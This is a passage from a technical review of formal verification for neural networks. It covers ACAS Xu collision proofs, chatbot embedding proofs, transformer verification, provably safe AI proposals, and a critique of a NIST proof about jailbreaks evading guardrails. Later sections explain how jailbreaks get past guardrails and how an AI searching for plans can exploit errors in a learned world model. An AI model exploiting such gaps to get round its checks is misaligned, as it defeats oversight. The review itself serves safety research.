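Training for robustness made this failure more common. On the images altered at radius 0.3 that changed people's answers, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network trained with PGD at that radius never agreed with them. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up. A crude feature such as the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in this dataset, and it remains intact after large changes to the image.

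The simplest remedy is a smaller radius. The CIFAR-10 radii in earlier sections, 2/255 and 8/255, are well below the 25/255 at which other researchers reliably fooled people. But a smaller radius covers fewer attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues found that training even at radii below 0.1 made MNIST networks more prone to invariance failures than ordinary networks.

A better measure of distance would also help, but finding a perfect one is as hard as solving the classification problem itself. A perfect measure would place every input closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Anyone who had it could classify every input correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

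Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks on digits they had rotated and shifted slightly. These networks agreed with people more often, but those trained for large radii still did worse than the ordinary network.

### Counterexamples that are not errors

A verifier can also report a violation that nobody would call a mistake. Some handwritten zeros look rather like sixes, and if a small change makes the network answer 6, local robustness fails even though either answer is reasonable. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues measured how often this happens with α,β-CROWN. They count a counterexample as a false positive if an expert would accept the network's new answer.

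Experts could not look at thousands of images, so the researchers used other classifiers instead, nine for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10. They accepted any class that about 30% of these classifiers chose. On one MNIST network at an L-infinity radius of 0.03, 48 of 695 counterexamples (6.9%) were false positives by this test. On one CIFAR-10 network, 12 of 615 (2.0%) were false positives.

They then checked the same counterexamples by hand. On MNIST, 13 of the 48 supposed false positives were real errors, and 44 of the other 647 counterexamples had acceptable answers. These counts give 79 false positives, or 11.4%, although the paper reports 12.86%. A change of 0.03 per pixel is far too small to turn one digit into another, so most of these images were probably ambiguous before the change.

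Their remedy is to let the network output any class that the other classifiers accept for the original image. On the MNIST network, this cut the false positives to 22 of 682 (3.2%) and raised the number of proved images from 294 to 307.

The new property is weaker. If the other classifiers accept both 1 and 7 for an image, the network may switch between them anywhere in the ball, even if a person would see a clear 1. The guarantee also depends on the outputs of nine other networks, which may make the same mistakes.

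### The ten ACAS Xu properties

Properties other than robustness can also leave out failures that matter. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have been a standard test for verifiers since Reluplex, and Ladner and colleagues still list them among the benchmarks for 2026.

The original system looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was difficult to fit on certified aircraft hardware. Its developers replaced the table with 45 networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. The system chooses a network based on its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. The network takes as input the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five options: "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system then advises the option with the lowest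 score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and tested them with Reluplex.

| | Situation | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 41 networks proved, 4 timed out |
| 2 | Same as 1 | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved |
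| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | proved |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away | "Clear of conflict" | proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | timed out |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | violated |
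| 9 | Intruder near, previous advice weak right | Strong left | proved |
| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | proved |

The two properties were violated for different reasons. The violation of property 8 exposed a real disagreement with the original table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. The violations of property 2 were acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice, so the specification was wrong.

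Proving these properties does little to show that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Property 3 covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, with both aircraft flying towards each other at 960 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the heading by 3 degrees per second, which moves the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they will come within 500 feet of each other even if the network satisfies property 3, and that counts as a near mid-air collision.

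### Following the aircraft until they meet

A proof that the system avoids collisions has to include the motion of the aircraft. The network's advice changes their positions, the new positions become its next input, and the loop repeats every second. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed this closed loop under generous assumptions: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows all advice immediately, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed.

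They worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all possible near-collisions into small cells by position, speed, heading and previous advice. The first attempt used 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid and run the networks on them. Keep only the states in which the network gives the advice that leads to the collision.
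4. Repeat until no earlier state is left, which rules out that collision, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. That is beyond the system's range, so the chain is a complete path from a safe start to a collision.

The search usually found a path to a collision within a minute. The original, unrounded networks also produced collisions from the same starting points. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into that path.

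Another collision developed over 159 seconds. A few seconds before the end, the angle to the intruder passed from −π to π and the advice switched from weak left to strong right. The two angles describe the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the input range. No small ball of inputs contains both, so a local robustness proof would treat them as unrelated.

Simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of random encounters, each with 1.5 million encounters, the number the developers had originally used to assess the system. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, each batch found about 17 collisions. When one aircraft was climbing or descending towards the other's altitude, it took about 14 batches to find a single collision. None of the collisions with a changing altitude occurred when the aircraft the system was steering flew faster than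 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

One safety proof covers a steered aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and an intruder flying at any speed up to 1,200 feet per second. It took 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes. Another covers a single pair of fixed speeds, 200 feet per second for the steered aircraft and 185 for the intruder. Both proofs apply to a system that rounds its inputs to the grid, so a developer relying on them would have to add the rounding to the deployed system. Rounding usually reduces performance only slightly. The method works for a network of any size because it only runs the network, but the network must have few inputs, or the grid becomes too large.

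The collisions are stronger evidence than the proofs. A collision with perfect sensors and a predictable intruder means the system has a design fault, but a proof of safety under those conditions does not rule out failure when the intruder turns or the sensors are wrong.

### Safe control with rounding errors

*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extended closed-loop proofs to cover unlimited time and the rounding in the deployed network. The method starts from rules that specify which actions are safe in each state. A proof about the physics shows that any allowed action leads to another safe state, so a controller that always follows the rules stays safe forever. The verifier then has to show only that the network always chooses an allowed action, even if an error of up to a stated size alters it.

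Some rules that are safe in exact arithmetic fail this test. Suppose a robot moves towards a wall and can change its speed v once every T seconds. At distance p from the wall, it is safe if p − T·v is not negative. When the robot reaches the wall, the only safe speed is exactly 0, and the smallest error causes a collision. Braking earlier only postpones the problem. Later errors can still push the robot forward, so the rules have to let it reverse.

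Teuber and colleagues found the same kind of fault in published rules for adaptive cruise control, which assumed that a car could always brake at exactly its maximum rate. They corrected the rules and proved that a network with 256 ReLUs follows them despite errors. Allowing for these errors raised the verification time from 2 minutes to 9. A second tool then took about an hour and a half to produce a fixed-point version of the network whose rounding errors stay within the limit.

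They also verified two networks from a vertical collision-avoidance system, which handle the cases where the current advice is "do not climb" or "do not descend". The complete set of networks for that system is unsafe, even though these two were proved correct.

This approach requires experts to build a correct model of the physics and prove a set of rules safe. If the car's brakes are weaker than the model assumes, for example, the proof no longer applies to the car. The networks in these studies are also small, with fewer than 300 ReLUs.

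### Boxes in embedding space

In proofs about text, most points in a box of sentence embeddings don't correspond to any sentence, so nobody can read what the box contains. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between a region of numbers and the meaning it is supposed to represent.

Casadio and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must admit to being a machine when a user asks. A developer can embed a question such as "Are you a robot?" and prove that a classifier recognises every point in a small ball around it, but the ball may contain no other sentence. The proof then doesn't cover a user who asks "Am I speaking with a person?", although the two questions have the same purpose. Enlarging the ball brings in more paraphrases but makes the proof harder, a trade-off the researchers found throughout their experiments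 with balls. A high percentage of balls may therefore be verified only because they are tiny.

A proved region can also contain sentences that don't belong there. One reported example is a misspelled message from a user who likes to chat to humans and asks "are you one?" The language model Vicuna rephrased it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. If the embedding function places this sentence inside the proved region, the classifier is guaranteed to misclassify it.

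To fix this, they build each region from meaning by drawing a box around the embedded variants of a sentence, as in the safeNLP benchmark. They also rotate the box to fit more closely, because an upright box is mostly empty space when, for example, the variants lie along a diagonal. The tightest convex shape would fit even more closely, but computing it takes too long in so many dimensions.

These boxes were easier to verify than balls and also contained more unseen paraphrases. The gain came partly from their size and partly from their shape. Training the classifier on PGD attacks inside the boxes further raised the share of boxes that could be verified, without reducing the number of paraphrases they contained.

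The extra work is checking that the generated variants keep their meaning, which Casadio and colleagues do with human reviewers and automatic measures of similarity. They recommend that developers report not only the share of regions proved, but also how many new paraphrases fall inside the regions and how often sentences with a different meaning do.

A deployed chatbot can also check whether each incoming sentence's embedding falls inside a proved box and use a fallback if it doesn't. The check takes only a few comparisons per dimension. It identifies sentences that the proof doesn't cover, but it can't detect a sentence that the embedding function has put in the wrong box.

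## Large models and proposals for provably safe AI

The chatbot proofs in the previous section cover a small classifier that takes the embedding of a sentence as input, but not the language model that generates the chatbot's replies. A language model takes text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Size is only one reason such a model is harder to verify than an image classifier.

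### Changing words instead of pixels

Tokens can only be replaced, inserted or deleted, not changed slightly like pixels. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a 20-token prompt has 20 × 50,256 = 1,005,120 variants that differ in exactly one token. A developer can check all of them without a verifier by running the model on each one. With two replaced tokens there are about 480 billion, and checking every variant soon becomes infeasible as more tokens are replaced.

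The number of changed tokens is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Inserting "not" can reverse a request, while a paraphrase can replace every token and keep the request the same. Researchers have no agreed ball for text, so they use lists of permitted edits, such as synonyms, or balls around embeddings, which bring in the embedding gap. Insertions and deletions are harder still to handle because they shift the position of every later token, and a transformer (the design behind most language models) uses those positions. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni, 2024) handles such edits by treating a transformer layer as a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one token at a time.

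The output is open-ended too. Nobody knows how to write "the reply contains no dangerous advice" as an inequality, the way one can write "the score for 7 stays highest". Verifiers therefore prove a much narrower property, that the most likely next token stays the same. If the system always picks the most likely token, a chain of such proofs can show that a whole reply stays the same. But if each proof succeeds 40% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-token reply is fully covered only about once in 10,000 attempts. Most chatbots also choose tokens partly at random, so a proof about the most likely token doesn't guarantee that the reply stays the same.

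Even a complete chain would not cover jailbreaks, the attacks that worry developers most. These are prompts written to make a model ignore its restrictions, and they usually look nothing like a harmless prompt with a small change.

### Products inside attention

In a ReLU network, each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. Attention layers multiply pairs of values that both depend on the input, so a verifier has to bound products of two unknowns.

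Suppose a and b each lie between 1 and 2. Since (a − 1)(b − 1) and (2 − a)(2 − b) can't be negative, two linear limits hold:

a·b ≥ a + b − 1

a·b ≥ 2a + 2b − 4

The first limit is exact at a = b = 1 and the second at a = b = 2. At a = b = 1.5, both give 2, although the true product is 2.25. Any weighted average of the two limits is also valid, so a verifier can adjust the weighting to suit the property being checked, much as α-CROWN adjusts its lines for a ReLU. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose two families of adjustable linear bounds for these products.

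If both ranges have width w, such a limit can be off by as much as w²/4. Each attention score in GPT-2 is a sum of 64 products. With ranges of width 1, the errors could total 16, enough to make the bound useless, but with ranges of width 0.1 they total at most 0.16. This is one reason proofs for transformers succeed only at tiny radii.

### What verifiers have proved about transformers

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends next-token verification to the full GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers. The method checks whether the most likely next token stays the same for every change to the embeddings within a given radius. Computing how all 50,257 token scores depend on the input is intractable, so the method tracks a limited number of them together. At a radius of 0.002, it certified 20 of 50 texts.

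These certificates are weaker than the proofs in earlier sections because the method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor chosen by experiment. At a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the texts, but some results were unsound. A factor of 2 removed every unsound result the researchers had found, for both GPT-2 and BERT-tiny, a model with 4.4 million parameters that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. This is useful evidence, but finding no errors in 50 texts is compatible with an error rate of almost 6%. The embeddings of ordinary words also differ by far more than 0.002, so a ball of this size will rarely contain any other text.

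Zonotope methods that enclose every layer's error do not need the safety factor. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies such a method to language models using the verifier CORA. The method is sound but can leave results undecided. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses the same approach for fairness, checking that no point in a region of embeddings leads to an output defined as unsafe.

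These results are still far from covering current models. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many as the smallest version of GPT-2. The billion-parameter Lipschitz certificates described earlier are for image classifiers without attention. Ladner and colleagues still call verification an open problem for neural networks far simpler than a chatbot.

### World model, specification and verifier

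Some researchers nevertheless want to base the safety of advanced AI on proofs. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, call this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Their plan needs four things to be true:

- People can state formally at least some of what a system must never do.
- AI systems can find a program that meets these requirements, together with a proof.
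- A short, simple program can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.
- Tamper-resistant hardware can refuse to run any program without a valid proof.

Some proponents of provably safe AI would use interpretability tools to work out what a network has learned, rewrite that knowledge as ordinary code and prove facts about the code, because they don't expect anyone to verify a huge network directly. This simpler program would then replace the network. Researchers have started to extract the part of a small transformer that performs one task and check it with an SMT solver, but only on small symbolic tasks. Nobody has turned the abilities of a large language model into readable code.

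*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a broader framework. Its co-authors include Christian Szegedy, who helped discover adversarial examples, and Clark Barrett, who helped build Reluplex. In this framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model.

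In the closed-loop study of ACAS Xu, for example, the world model was a simplified model of the two aircraft's motion, the specification was that they avoid a near-collision, and the verifier was a search backwards from collisions.

The guarantee can be a probability, but it is only as reliable as the world model. If the verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important, the overall chance of harm could be as high as about 1%. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this dependence and want world models that represent their own uncertainty.

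A developer can apply the framework in three ways, which differ in what the verifier has to analyse. The hardest is to prove a fact about the network itself for every input it could receive. The second is to let an unverified network propose a plan or a program and check each proposal before anyone uses it. The verifier then handles one concrete object at a time, and a failed proof only means that the proposal is rejected. The third is to add a monitor and a simple verified fallback controller to the network. The last two need no proof about the weights, which makes them more realistic for large models, but the system still needs a specification and a fallback that is safe whenever it takes over.

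### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs will not give strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the world only through a model. For the threats people care about most, such as an engineered virus, Dickson thinks an adequate model would need detail about human biology that no one can supply or measure. Dickson also doubts that AI will be able to build such models before the danger arrives. A certificate for a physical machine goes out of date if someone alters the machine, so a buyer would have to keep inspecting the machine to rely on the certificate.

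Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered this and other criticism in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann agrees that every guarantee is relative to a world model, but argues that a model can be good enough for a particular use without describing everything. Engineers already use such models when they calculate the load on a bridge. A developer can also choose a requirement that avoids the difficult science. For example, proving that a DNA synthesiser makes only sequences from an approved list doesn't require a model of the human body, although someone still has to decide what belongs on the list.

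This reply works well for machines with narrow jobs. It helps much less with a general assistant that talks to people, because what the assistant says can cause harm in any number of ways, and restricting it to a short list of approved answers would make it useless. AI now writes large proofs about software, which is evidence against Dickson on whether AI can help in time with that half of the work. For the other half, no one has shown that AI can supply a trustworthy model of a person or a society.

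None of Dickson's main objections depends on adversarial inputs. An incomplete model of biology would be a problem even if every network were perfectly robust, and tampering involves an adversary who changes the machine rather than its input.

Adversarial inputs become a central problem if the world model is a neural network. An AI that searches for a plan the world model rates as safe is, in effect, attacking that model. Suppose the world model wrongly approves one dangerous plan in a million. A single random plan will almost never expose the error, but a search through ten million independent plans is almost certain to find one, and if the error makes that plan look unusually good, the AI will choose it. PGD finds errors that random noise misses for the same reason. A developer who relies on a learned world model would therefore also need to prove that model robust, which brings back the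 verification problem the framework was meant to avoid.

### Why software proofs have advanced faster

AI has made proofs about ordinary software much easier to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needs around 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

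EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a guarantee that covers only 239 entry points, inputs under 64 MB, and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion.

A proof about ordinary software can cover very large inputs because programs repeat the same steps. A program that reads a file byte by byte runs the same few instructions on each pass. If the reading position is inside the buffer before a pass, and the program checks the limit before moving on, the position is still inside afterwards. This argument covers files of every length, including a 64 MB file, which is much larger than a photograph or most prompts. The size of the input space therefore can't be what makes neural networks hard to verify. A proof about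 a network has no comparable steps to use, because training adjusts all the weights together and nobody assigns each one a purpose, so verifiers compute bounds and check large numbers of cases instead.

Software also has better specifications. "Does not crash" means the same for every library, and Anthropic's team converted existing fuzz tests, which run a program on random inputs, into formal statements. Apple could prove that its new encryption code followed two published federal standards, but no published standard defines a harmless chatbot reply. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that even in software, now that proofs are easier to produce, the main difficulty is specification and modelling. If so, better proof-writing alone will do little to help verify chatbots.

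Software is also easier to repair than a neural network. When a proof about software fails, a programmer can often correct a few lines without touching the rest. Fixing one behaviour of a network usually requires further training, which can change its outputs on other inputs and invalidate earlier proofs.

Software verification can still protect the programs that run a model. Sutter (2026) reports in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean* that the TensorLean project proved 83 of 149 GPU routines correct and found 38 bugs. Cryptography can prove that a reply came from the model a provider had committed to, as Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes. A jailbroken model could pass both checks while giving instructions for a weapon.

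### The NIST proof

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publicised a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev. According to NIST, Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompt can always defeat a system's guardrails (the filters and rules that block unacceptable requests), however many rules its developers write. If the conclusion followed from the proof, it would rule out a large part of the programme for provably safe AI.

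Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem due to Gregory Chaitin:

1. Choose a length n and consider the statement "no program of n bits or fewer outputs x", where x is a prompt that the policy blocks.
2. There are finitely many programs that short, and each outputs at most one prompt. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, so the statement is true for some of them.
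3. Suppose that a checker could verify the statement for one of these prompts. A search program could then go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt whose proof the checker accepts.
4. The search program has to store n, which takes about log₂ n bits, plus a fixed amount of code. For large n, it is shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program so short can output.

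This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify such a statement for large n, even though many of them are true.

The argument is sound as far as step 4, but the unprovable statement is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful or gets past a filter. Every x in the argument is, by definition, a prompt that the policy already blocks. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy therefore doesn't follow.

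A help desk system that answers ten fixed questions with ten fixed replies and blocks everything else illustrates the gap. The theorem applies to this system because it blocks infinitely many prompts. The system is not very useful, but it is robust, because no prompt can extract anything except the ten replies, which a person can read in advance.

Vassilev gives a second theorem for real models, which accept only prompts of limited length. Its proof has an additional gap. In one case, the statement about program length is false for every blocked prompt. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker doesn't verify the statement, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify. A suitable choice of n may repair this when the limit on prompt length is large, though the repaired theorem would still be about program length. Because there are finitely many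 prompts, someone could in principle test them all, though Vassilev rightly points out that the Earth doesn't have the resources to do so.

A filter can be safe despite incompleteness if it blocks every prompt that it can't prove acceptable, just as a sound verifier returns "undecided" when its bounds are too loose. The filter then refuses some acceptable prompts because it can't prove that they are acceptable, but it lets no harmful prompt through. Such proofs require a formal definition of "acceptable", which doesn't exist for ordinary language.

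*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues from several theorems that nobody can verify the alignment of a general AI, whether it stays fixed or modifies itself. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide correctly for every possible program whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. But a developer needs a proof for only one program, and can reject any design for which no proof is found. Trakhtenbrot's theorem concerns statements about finite structures of every size, whereas a particular computer has a fixed size. These theorems rule out a universal verifier that works for any program an AI might write, but they don't rule out all verification of learned systems, since Reluplex already decides linear properties of any given ReLU network in exact arithmetic.

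NIST recommends that organisations keep searching for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against them and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This advice doesn't depend on the proof, and the case for it is mainly empirical. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.
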